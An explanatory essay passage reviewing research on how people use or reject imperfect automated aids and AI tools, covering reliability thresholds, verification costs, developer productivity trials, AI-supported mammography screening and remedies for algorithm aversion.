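The studies compared performance with and without an imperfect aid, on tasks where people could also see the raw information. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from them. A comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few scored 2 or −2 because some studies had tested several levels of reliability. The best-fitting straight line rose with reliability and crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

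Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe this method in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, although they count 16 studies instead of 20. They point out that statistical significance depends on how many people took part, so a trivial benefit can score 1 in a large experiment and a substantial benefit can score 0 in a small one.

They therefore repeated the analysis using the size of each difference, measured as Cohen's d. They dropped some of the original studies, mostly for lack of a suitable comparison, and added three others, which gave them 34 comparisons from 12 studies. The best-fitting line was

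d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

This line crosses zero at 65%, close to the original estimate, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. (A later version of the analysis gave 67%, according to *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms*.)

The estimate is also fragile because only two of the 12 studies found that people did worse with an aid, and the same research group ran both. One was the Illinois gauge experiment, in which frequent false alarms made students slower and less accurate than students with no aid. The other ten found no harm from any aid, so they would give no break-even point on their own. But none of those ten tested an aid that was right less than 67% of the time, so there is very little evidence from other research groups about aids worse than that.

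The aviation agency wanted a reliability threshold to judge its Conflict Probe, which predicts up to 20 minutes ahead whether two aircraft will come too close. Whether the system passed depended on which cases Rein and colleagues counted. Its reliability was above 65% if they included every pair of aircraft that it correctly left alone, but below 65% if they included none. Another aid in their analysis was right 95% of the time, yet it caught only 40% of the targets and 60% of its alarms were false. People still did better with it than without it. A rule that an aid must be "70% reliable" therefore means little unless someone specifies which cases count.

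### Why poor aids do more harm to busy people

People's workload seems to matter as much as the aid's reliability. In the data Rein and colleagues collected, every comparison in which people had only one task favoured the aid. All nine comparisons that went against the aid came from experiments in which people had several tasks and the aid helped with one of the less important ones.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) compared quiet and busy periods within one experiment. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, searched the ground for camouflaged objects and watched gauges for system failures. Three of the four groups had an aid that sounded an alert when it detected a failure. One aid was perfect. The other two were 60% reliable, and one made mostly false alarms while the other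 made mostly misses.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | 60% aid, mostly false alarms | 60% aid, mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

Even the poor aids more than halved the pilots' response times when they had little else to do, but busy pilots with a poor aid missed far more failures than busy pilots with no aid. Each group had only about ten pilots, and each pilot faced ten failures, so the percentages are rough, but the differences under high workload are large.

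The researchers also tracked where the pilots looked. After an alert in a busy period, pilots with the perfect aid looked at the gauges within about 4.5 seconds. Pilots who were used to false alarms took 16 seconds and then examined the gauges for longer before responding. In quiet periods, pilots whose aid missed failures watched the gauges more than pilots with no aid did (19% of the time against 13%). This left them less time to search the ground, and they tended to find fewer objects there, so the poor aids did not help these pilots with their other work either.

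An imperfect aid can still help busy people. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* reports a simulation in which 24 participants received advice on how to keep aircraft apart. Even when the advice was unreliable, it improved their performance and reduced their workload in medium and heavy traffic. Participants trusted the unreliable advice less than the reliable advice but depended on it just as much.

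### A 60% aid still carries information

The 70% threshold describes what happened when people used aids in these experiments, but a less reliable aid can in principle still improve accuracy. Suppose half the cases contain a signal, and a person and an aid are each right 69% of the time (a d' of 1) and make independent errors. Combining their judgments optimally would make the person right about 74% of the time. Even an aid that was right only 60% of the time would raise the person's accuracy to about 71%.

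When the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely, an aid is useless only if it is right 50% of the time. An aid that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time if the user knows to reverse its answers.

An optimal user can also ignore a useless aid and do as well as they would alone. If an aid makes people perform worse, they must be following it when they should not, or it must interfere with their work in some other way. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may continue to depend on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. The drone pilots may have made that mistake, but the alerts may also have distracted them. An alert interrupts whatever the pilot is doing, and even deciding to ignore it takes some attention.

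### When an alarm is worth checking

People can often check an alarm before they act on it. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once and had an aid for one of them. The better the aid, the more often people followed it without checking. When about 70% of alarms were true, people were about as likely to follow an alarm without checking as to check it. For reports of no danger, this happened when about 60% were true.

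Schuler estimated when people stop checking an aid, while Wickens and Dixon estimated when an aid starts to improve performance, so this result does not confirm the 70% threshold. The data on checking came from only three studies for alarms and two for silence. People's willingness to check presumably depends on how much work it takes, so experiments with easier checks could have produced a different figure.

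Schuler also presents a rule for what people ought to do, which Jessie Yang, the dissertation's supervisor, proposed. If checking always reveals the truth, a person should check an alarm when its positive predictive value lies between two limits:

lower limit = cost of checking / (gain from a hit + loss from a miss)

upper limit = 1 − cost of checking / (gain from a correct rejection + loss from a false alarm)

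People should check an alarm when its chance of being true is between a lower and an upper limit. Below the lower limit they should ignore it, and above the upper limit they should act on it without checking. Suppose a right decision gains one point, a wrong one loses one point, and each check loses half a point. People should then check alarms that are between 25% and 75% likely to be true. If a check loses only a tenth of a point, the range widens to between 5% and 95%.

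If a miss loses 100 points instead of one and a check still loses half a point, the lower limit falls to 0.5%. A system that raises mostly false alarms can therefore be well worth having when a miss loses far more than a check.

In Schuler's own experiment, 125 students came closer to following this rule as they gained experience with an aid. Schuler nevertheless calls for more research to test the rule.

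### How often a draft has to be right

The same reasoning applies to an AI tool that writes a draft. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand, checking a draft takes 8 minutes, and a bad draft is useless, so the person has to start again. If the tool produces a good draft with probability p, and checking catches every bad one, the average time per task is

time with the tool = 8 + (1 − p) × 30

This is less than 30 minutes when p is greater than 8/30, or about 27%, so a tool that fails seven times in ten can still save a little time. If half its drafts are good, the average task takes 23 minutes.

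The break-even success rate is the time it takes to check a draft divided by the time the task takes by hand, so it differs between people. It is 13% for a beginner who needs an hour for the task and 80% for an expert who needs 10 minutes. The beginner could therefore be right to adopt a tool that the expert is right to reject, though the beginner may also be worse at spotting bad drafts.

Time spent writing instructions and waiting for the draft raises the threshold. If this takes 5 minutes, the tool in the original example has to succeed 43% of the time. The threshold is lower if the person can repair a bad draft. If a repair takes 10 minutes, then even if every draft is bad, the person spends only 18 minutes checking and repairing each one, or 23 including the instructions and the wait.

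OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar calculation to a set of tasks from 44 occupations that take an expert seven hours on average. It considers an expert who asks a model to do the task, reviews the result, tries again if it is unsatisfactory, and does the task by hand if no attempt is good enough. The paper found that this could save time and money.

The saving was much smaller than the models' speed alone would suggest. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that OpenAI announced leading models could complete these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. With review and rework included, GPT-5 made the experts only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Lijo calculates that review time would limit the gain to 3.6 times even if every draft were perfect. In the 30-minute example, the limit is 30/8, or 3.75 times. Better models can bring people closer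 to these limits, but people can raise them only by checking faster or not checking at all.

### Errors that get past the check

People do not catch every error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models checking as a task that can take more effort the more thorough it is. A quick look reveals the obvious errors, but finding the rest may require redoing the calculation or consulting an expert.

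Suppose the 8-minute check catches 80% of bad drafts and the rest go out with their errors. The last column of the table shows how many minutes of later work an undetected error can cause before the tool is no longer worth using. For now, we assume that the person makes no errors when working by hand.

| Good drafts | Average time with the tool | Undetected errors per 100 tasks | Break-even cost of an undetected error |
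|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24.8 min | 14 | 37 min |
| 50% | 20.0 min | 10 | 100 min |
| 70% | 15.2 min | 6 | 247 min |
| 90% | 10.4 min | 2 | 980 min |

With 70% good drafts, the tool saves 14.8 minutes per task and lets through 0.06 errors per task, so it breaks even when an undetected error takes about 247 minutes (14.8/0.06) to fix. If an error takes an hour to fix, the tool is clearly worth using. If it takes a week, the person should check more carefully or do the work by hand. Lijo proposes that studies of AI tools report this break-even time, so that readers can compare it with the time an error takes to fix in their own work.

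The comparison changes if people also make errors by hand. If they leave an undetected error in 4% of tasks, the tool with 70% good drafts adds only about 3 errors per 100 tasks, and it breaks even at about 500 minutes lost per error, twice the earlier figure. People who expect a tool to make no errors, even though they make some themselves, will reject it too often.

A study that measures only time will make careless use of an aid look efficient. Lijo cites an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and others in which some management consultants used an AI model. On tasks that suited the model, they were 25% faster than consultants without it. On a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities, they were also faster but 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

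Lijo also works out when a person should stop checking. Suppose that checking a draft for errors takes 5 minutes on average, repairing an error takes 10, and an undetected error wastes 600. Checking then saves time on average if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error, which is 5/(600 − 10). To be 95% confident that a tool errs less often than that, a person would have to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors, which few people are likely to have done before they stopped checking.

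Now suppose a person in this position believes the tool makes a tenth as many errors as it does. If at least 8.5% of its drafts contain an error, this person saves about 12 minutes per task by checking less, but loses 33 minutes overall once the extra undetected errors are included. Someone who believes it makes ten times as many errors as it does loses only about 7 minutes, through unnecessary checking. Too little trust was the worse mistake with the 93% reliable detector, but too much trust is worse in Lijo's example, because an undetected error wastes far more time than a check takes.

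In a small test of this model, Lijo had one AI system check financial briefs that another had drafted. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the checker examined 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. The result supports the reasoning, but people may respond differently.

### When rejection is reasonable

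People have good reason to reject a tool if checking its work takes almost as long as doing the work. If a draft takes 25 minutes to check and 30 to write, the tool has to succeed more than 83% of the time to save time. For example, a lawyer may have to read a whole contract to check a summary of it, and that reading is most of the work of writing the summary.

People also have good reason to reject the tool if they tend to miss the errors it makes. Suppose their check catches only 20% of bad drafts instead of 80%. If 70% of drafts are good, the average time per task falls from 15.2 minutes to 9.8, because the person redoes fewer drafts. This makes the tool seem much more useful, but undetected errors rise from 6 to 24 per 100 tasks, and the break-even point falls from 247 minutes lost per undetected error to 84.

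Sometimes a person has relevant information that the aid lacks, such as when the radiologists had a patient's clinical history and the AI had only the X-ray. This is usually a reason to overrule the aid in a particular case. It justifies dropping the aid altogether only if such cases are common or the person can't identify them.

Severe consequences can also justify rejecting an aid, and people say they want more accuracy when more is at stake. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) reports a September 2024 online survey of adults in four English-speaking countries. Among the 170 people who answered both questions, 24.1% said accuracy was "extremely important" in AI tools they used for work, compared with 8.8% for tools in their personal lives. Including "very important" answers raises the figures to 67.0% and 32.9%.

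A higher standard at work is reasonable if errors there do more harm, so the same person could sensibly reject a tool at work and use it at home. But respondents were asked only how important accuracy was, and the survey didn't define accuracy, measure how many errors people would accept, or record what they did. Someone can consider accuracy extremely important and still use a tool that often errs, because they check all its output. High stakes can also be a reason to use an aid, if it prevents more serious errors than it causes.

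### Software developers with AI tools

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run two trials to test whether AI tools save experienced programmers time. It paid open-source developers to work on their own projects and decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI.

In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Experts in economics had predicted that they would take 39% less time, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38% less, according to the study's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. A developer who refused the tools that spring would, on average, have finished sooner, so as far as time was concerned, refusing them was sensible and not disuse.

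The tools may have saved time on some tasks even though they slowed developers down on average. Lijo reanalysed the 246 tasks and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how one averages the times. Developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. The data are consistent with AI saving time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. If the true figure was high, the developers would have done best to use AI selectively, but the trial cannot show which tasks they should have chosen.

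METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

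The real saving was probably larger, because by then many developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they were unwilling to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI was probably most useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report their hours. METR considers the results only very weak evidence of how large the saving was.

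*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for these missing tasks and developers, and estimates speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the context. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour high speedups, so the estimates are better read as a test of how much the selection could matter than as a best guess.

The two trials suggest that the case for rejecting a tool can weaken within a year, and AI coding tools have continued to improve since. A developer who tried one in early 2025, found that it slowed them down and never tried another may have been right to reject it then, but still avoiding these tools could now be disuse. Neither trial settles how AI affects the quality of the work. Some developers in the second trial said that their finished code, or the amount of testing and documentation they wrote, differed depending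 on whether they had used AI, and a comparison of hours leaves this out.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial, which tested AI in Swedish breast cancer screening, measured errors as well as workload. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system sorted the mammograms for reading by either one or two radiologists and helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

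*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the rate of interval cancers as its main result. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Their rate is a good measure of how often screening misses cancer, though some of these cancers may not have been visible at the time.

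| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. But the trial tested whether AI raised the rate by more than 20%, and the confidence interval, which runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, rules this out. Screening with AI also detected a significantly larger share of the cancers without more false alarms. In signal detection terms, d' rose from about 2.8 to 3.0, so the gain did not come merely from a greater readiness to call women back.

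In earlier results from the trial, AI reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. AJMC, a healthcare journal, quotes lead author Jessie Gommers as saying the results potentially justify using AI to relieve pressure on radiologists.

In this trial, an imperfect aid was worth using because it saved work without increasing the errors that matter most. The way the AI was used probably helped. In the experiment where radiologists saw an AI's estimates and gained nothing on average, any benefit depended on each radiologist weighing those estimates correctly. In the Swedish trial, the AI also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, so part of the benefit did not depend on anyone's trust in it. But the trial compared two complete ways of screening, so its results cannot separate the effect of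 this sorting from the effect of helping radiologists find suspicious areas. Radiologists may still have rejected some of that help when they should have accepted it.

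## What helps people use an imperfect aid well?

The ideal remedy for disuse would make people depend on an aid more when it is right, but not when it is wrong. Many remedies increase dependence in both cases. This still reduces errors when the aid is good, so people can easily mistake such a remedy for the ideal one.

Suppose a person who is right 84% of the time alone moves their criterion by 0.4 standard deviations towards the aid's answer. A fully effective remedy would persuade them to move it by 1.32, the best shift for an aid that is right 93% of the time.

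| | Before the remedy | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the aid when it is right | 92% | 99% |
| Agrees with the aid when it is wrong | 27% | 63% |
| Errors in 1,000 cases with a 93% aid | 94 | 51 |
| Errors in 1,000 cases with a 60% aid | 158 | 256 |

With the 93% aid, the remedy nearly halves people's errors, although they follow more than twice as much wrong advice. If they treat a 60% aid the same way, they make far more errors than the 159 they would make alone. A study that tests a remedy with a single good aid therefore can't show whether people have learned to use aids well or only to follow them.

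To find out what helps people use an imperfect aid well, researchers need to score responses to right and wrong advice separately. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* does this for software that marks possible undersea threats, but few studies of remedies report both scores.

### Feedback and training

Feedback on results is promising because it shows people how accurate the aid is. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students took account of an adviser's record only if they learned the right answers. But feedback showed them only how often the adviser was right, not when, and many gave up a correct answer because an adviser with a perfect record argued against it.

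Feedback can correct what Beck and colleagues call appraisal errors, in which people misjudge which option is better, but not action errors, in which they knowingly choose the worse one. In 2007, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce tried to control both by combining feedback with scenario training, in which people work through example decisions, and disuse fell to 29%.

This is much lower than the 81% of Cameron students who had earlier insisted on their own answers, but the experiments differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of the training. A low disuse rate also does not by itself show good judgement, since training that simply praised automation might produce one too. People who have learned to choose well should also turn down an aid that is worse than they are.

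Most research on people and modern AI gives participants little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on results. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition.

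The table shows how people working with AI compared with whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Positive values of Hedges' g mean the combination did better. The ranges are 95% credible intervals.

| | With feedback on results | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies in which the AI's output came with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

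Feedback seemed to matter most when people also saw explanations, and it made no clear difference when they didn't. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from results how much to rely on the AI. This makes sense because an explanation can sound equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong. Someone who sees the results can learn which explanations tend to go with wrong answers, which would help them reject bad advice without also rejecting good advice.

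But the evidence for this is thin. Only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways, such as by using tasks that suited people better. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each factor that the 2024 analysis had considered, one at a time, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

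Most of the studies also reported only average performance, which hides any improvement during the session. Berger and colleagues found three studies with data on individual trials. In these, participants learned to follow an AI that outperformed them, but only if the task offered informative signals.

The Flinders experiments show that feedback is not always enough. Participants learned the right answer after every sample but still made more errors than they would have by copying the aid. They could see that the aid was usually right, but the samples it got wrong looked much like the others.

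Explanations of where an aid is weak may be more useful than explanations only of why it errs. When the Cameron students learned why the detector might make mistakes, they relied on it more, whether or not it was reliable enough to justify this. By contrast, Rieger and others reported in 2025 that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved the joint performance of people and AI in a control task. Someone who knows that a detector is poor at spotting soldiers in shadow can ignore it there and follow it elsewhere.

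Feedback is also hard to provide in many jobs. A doctor may never find out whether a diagnosis was right, and a financial adviser may wait years to see how an investment turns out. Employers could partly solve this by mixing past cases with known answers in with new ones, as long as those cases resemble the new ones.

### A small say in the answer

People are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answers, even slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to forecast the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a mathematics test. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy and could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

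Three groups had to choose at the start whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for all 20 students. Among people who could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model. The share was 73% among those who could overrule it for 10 students, and 76% among those who could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

A second study, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

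| Largest permitted adjustment | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

Nearly as many people chose to use an algorithm's forecasts when they could change them by 2 percentiles as when they could change them by 10, although a change of 2 can hardly correct a forecast that is off by 17.5. People also adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed to. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily much. The effect may not be specific to algorithms, since in a supplementary study people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them.

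In both studies, people who could adjust the model were more likely to use it, and so made smaller errors than those who could not. In a third study, people who had been free to modify the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process, thought better of the model and were more likely to choose an algorithm for later forecasts. By then they had learned how well their first forecasts had done, so the benefit may last even after people see errors.

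However, this remedy increases dependence on good and bad forecasts alike. People in the first two studies committed to the model before they saw any of its forecasts, so the same offer might well have attracted them to a worse model. It is a good way to persuade people to use an algorithm already shown to outperform them, but it doesn't help them find out whether an algorithm does.

Dietvorst and colleagues cite several studies in which people's adjustments made algorithmic forecasts worse, though people could in principle change mainly the forecasts that were wrong. A tight limit on adjustments restricts the damage. Sele and Chugunova reported in 2024 that putting a human in the loop increased the uptake of automated decisions but reduced their accuracy.

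Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a different task in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. They asked whether understanding the model would work as well as being able to change it. Their 280 participants used the weather, the time and the type of day to predict how many bikes people would rent in a given hour. The model's predictions were off by about 80 bikes on average. Half of the participants saw charts of how each factor affected those predictions.

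Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes raised the share who chose the model from 51% to 74%. The charts made little difference to this choice, as 64% of people who saw them chose the model and 60% of those who didn't. People who saw the charts had a slightly lower average error (109 bikes against 116), but this could easily be chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect this small reliably. They also showed the charts only once, before the predictions began, so people had to use them from memory.

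Participants who could change the model's predictions freely had an average error of 100 bikes, so most of them would have done better to use the predictions unchanged. Still, 68 people beat the model, 67 of whom had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people can find and correct a model's shortcomings. Some of them probably did, but luck could explain much of the result. About 165 people could see and change the predictions, and someone who altered each one at random by a few bikes would beat the model almost half the time.

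### Describing the same aid differently

Other remedies change how people think of the aid without changing the aid itself. Reich and colleagues found that people assume algorithms cannot learn from mistakes, so they presented the algorithm's past errors as a stage in learning. In one study, 300 people chose either a psychologist or an algorithm to judge somebody's personality, and could win a $1 bonus if they picked the more accurate one.

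| What people learned about the algorithm | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% |
| It was right 80% of the time | 51% |
| It was right 60% of the time in its first three months, 70% in its first six and 80% in its first year | 66% |

The last description adds information to the one before it. If the figures are cumulative and the cases were spread evenly over the year, the algorithm must have been right 90% of the time in the second half. Someone choosing an adviser for the next case has good reason to prefer this algorithm to one that has been right 80% of the time throughout, so part of the increase probably came from sound reasoning.

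A label can make people more willing to use an aid without helping them use it well. In another study, 200 people decided whether to judge the quality of an artwork themselves or leave it to a machine. When the researchers called the machine an "algorithm", 44% handed over the decision, compared with 67% when they called it a "machine learning algorithm". People can't tell from the longer name how accurate the machine is, and a company could give that name to a bad product as easily as to a good one.

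Tariq and colleagues changed what people took to be normal. Their 594 participants read about a college that had tested either an admissions officer or an algorithm on the applications of 100 former students, 30 of whom had failed to graduate. The officer or algorithm missed 16 of those 30. Participants then recommended using either officers or algorithms in the future.

| | Still recommended the officer after the officer's errors | Still recommended the algorithm after its errors |
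|---|---|---|
| Most colleges use officers | 55% | 11% |
| Most colleges use algorithms | 18% | 19% |

Presenting algorithms as the usual practice removed the double standard, but mainly by making people less forgiving of the officer. Support for the algorithm rose by only about 8 points. That limited support was reasonable, because the algorithm caught only 14 of the students who failed, while picking 30 applications at random would catch 9. People also still judged the algorithm's errors as somewhat more serious than the officer's. Common use is weak evidence of quality, so a remedy that relies on it will work as well for a bad algorithm that most colleges use as for a good one.

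### Graded alarms

An aid can also help people be selective by giving them more informative output, such as a graded alarm, whose levels show how likely the danger is. For example, the imaginary detector from the discussion of false alarms watches 10,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous. At its usual threshold it raises 590 alarms, 95 of them true. It could instead give an urgent alarm for those where the evidence also passes the highest threshold considered in that discussion, and a caution for the rest.

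| | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Urgent alarm | 61 | 13 | 82% |
| Caution | 34 | 482 | 7% |

Grading the warnings doesn't make the detector more accurate, but it lets users treat some of the 590 alarms differently from others. The programmer who took ten minutes to investigate a warning, and lost half an hour to each missed fault, was right to ignore every warning from such a detector when the warnings were ungraded. With graded warnings, the programmer could investigate just the 74 urgent ones and find 61 real faults, which would take about 12 hours and save about 30.

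The drawback is that a third of the true alarms now arrive as cautions, which people may learn to ignore. If a miss would be a disaster, the operator has to respond to both levels, so the grading helps mainly by showing which alarm to deal with first.

Experiments on graded alarms have had mixed results. In 1988, Robert Sorkin and two colleagues reported that alarms graded by likelihood could help people divide their attention between two tasks. But student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's study did no better with a three-level alert than with a two-level one, and the Flinders participants seem to have ignored the strength of the aid's evidence. A few clearly different levels may be easier to use than a number that people must read every time, though that would not explain the pilots' results.

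### Advice on some cases only

If people ignore signs of how strong an aid's evidence is, a designer can have the aid give no answer when its evidence is weak. Suppose the aid with a d' of 3 does this whenever its evidence is within half a standard deviation of the midpoint. It would skip 136 cases in 1,000, including 44 of the 67 it would have got wrong, and 97% of its remaining answers would be right. A person with a d' of 2 who copied those answers and judged the other cases alone would make about 44 errors in total, without having to weigh any probabilities. They would make 51 if the aid answered every case and they made the best possible use of its answers.

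People might resent an aid that sometimes refuses to help. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to such an aid in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They recruited 600 people online and analysed data from the 455 who passed their checks. Each participant made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good, and the AI's recommendation was always one of those two. Participants answered first, saw the advice and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they had been right.

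One group received advice on every question. The other group read that the AI would advise only when it judged that its input would help, and on two of the middle four questions they saw only the message "No advice available." On the last two questions, both groups received advice, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

| | AI that always advised | AI that sometimes withheld advice | Difference |
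|---|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own expertise highly (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |

The drop among people with less confidence in their expertise was not statistically significant, but the two groups' reactions differed significantly from each other (p = 0.016 with controls). People's reactions to the silences varied with how expert they believed they were, but not with how accurate their first answers were.

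The selective AI seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance more than it raised acceptance. Among self-rated experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance of the constant advice fell from 57% early in the session to 41% later. With the selective AI, it rose from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, since evaluating advice is tiring and these experts reported less burden when the AI sometimes gave no advice. In their analysis, however, the lower burden accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

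The advice itself may be part of the reason people reject it. On two of the middle questions, the AI that always advised recommended the second good option even to people who had already chosen the first. A confident person might reasonably lose patience with an adviser who suggests pointless changes. Wolczynski and colleagues found that experts the AI had disagreed with more often did not accept less advice afterwards, but they had so few experts that they could have missed a modest effect.

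The experiment can't show whether people became more selective, because the AI never gave bad advice. Experts may have, since the increase among them seemed larger when their first answer was wrong, and more of their final answers were correct. But both findings are exploratory, and the experts might also have accepted more wrong advice if there had been any.

The AI also withheld advice at random. A real system would withhold its least reliable answers, so the advice it did give would deserve more trust. Relying on it more would then be justified even if people got no better at telling good advice from bad. The risk is to users with little confidence in their own judgement, who would lose help on the cases that are hardest for the AI, and perhaps for them too.

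### What the averages leave out

In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined 89 effects from 32 experimental studies of ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The remedies worked on average, but the effect was small by the usual standards (effect size 0.23). Changes to the setting where people used the algorithm worked best (g = 0.55). The researchers recommend further work on two of these changes, telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

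These figures measure how much the remedies reduced aversion, but not whether people made better decisions or also accepted more of the algorithm's mistakes. By this measure, the "machine learning" label is a success, and so is any remedy that makes people follow an aid that is right 60% of the time as closely as one that is right 93% of the time. Popularity, like custom, doesn't show that an algorithm is accurate, since it can have many satisfied users who have never checked its answers.

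### Letting the aid decide alone

When an aid is much better than the person using it, the simplest remedy is to let the aid decide alone. The Flinders participants made 98 errors per 1,000, and letting the 93% aid decide alone would reduce that to 67, with no training or persuasion. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also supports this approach for AI that is better than its users.

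The first loss is whatever the person could have added. Someone who perfectly combined their own evidence with this aid's answers would prevent another 16 errors, though the Flinders results give little reason to expect that of most people. The loss is more serious when the person knows things the aid doesn't, as the radiologists did when they had a patient's clinical history, because a history that nobody reads can't be used to overrule the aid.

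An organisation also loses a source of warning when its staff stop judging cases themselves. Suppose a hospital buys new scanners and the accuracy of its detection software falls from 93% to 80%. Radiologists who still judge cases themselves may notice that they disagree with the software more often. If nobody looks at the images, the fall may go unnoticed until patients come to harm. Regularly checking a sample of cases would reduce this risk, but somebody would have to stay skilled enough to do it.

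People may also refuse to give up all control over decisions. In the first forecasting study by Dietvorst and colleagues, only 32% chose a model they could not change. Allowing small adjustments more than doubled the number who accepted the model, and it reduces accuracy only slightly. An employer who insists on full automation could therefore get less use from the aid than one who allows small changes.

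Organisations can let the aid decide some cases and have a person decide the rest. The aid that withholds its answer when its evidence is weak could decide 864 of every 1,000 cases by itself and pass the other 136 to a person. There would again be about 44 errors in total, and the person would have less than a seventh of the work. About 23 of those errors would be in cases that nobody looked at. A person who examined every case and weighed the aid's evidence perfectly would reduce the total to 36, so leaving the clear cases to the aid adds at most 8 errors per 1,000. That estimate assumes that the aid's evidence is as strong as it appears. If the aid is sometimes badly wrong when its evidence looks strong, nobody will check those cases.
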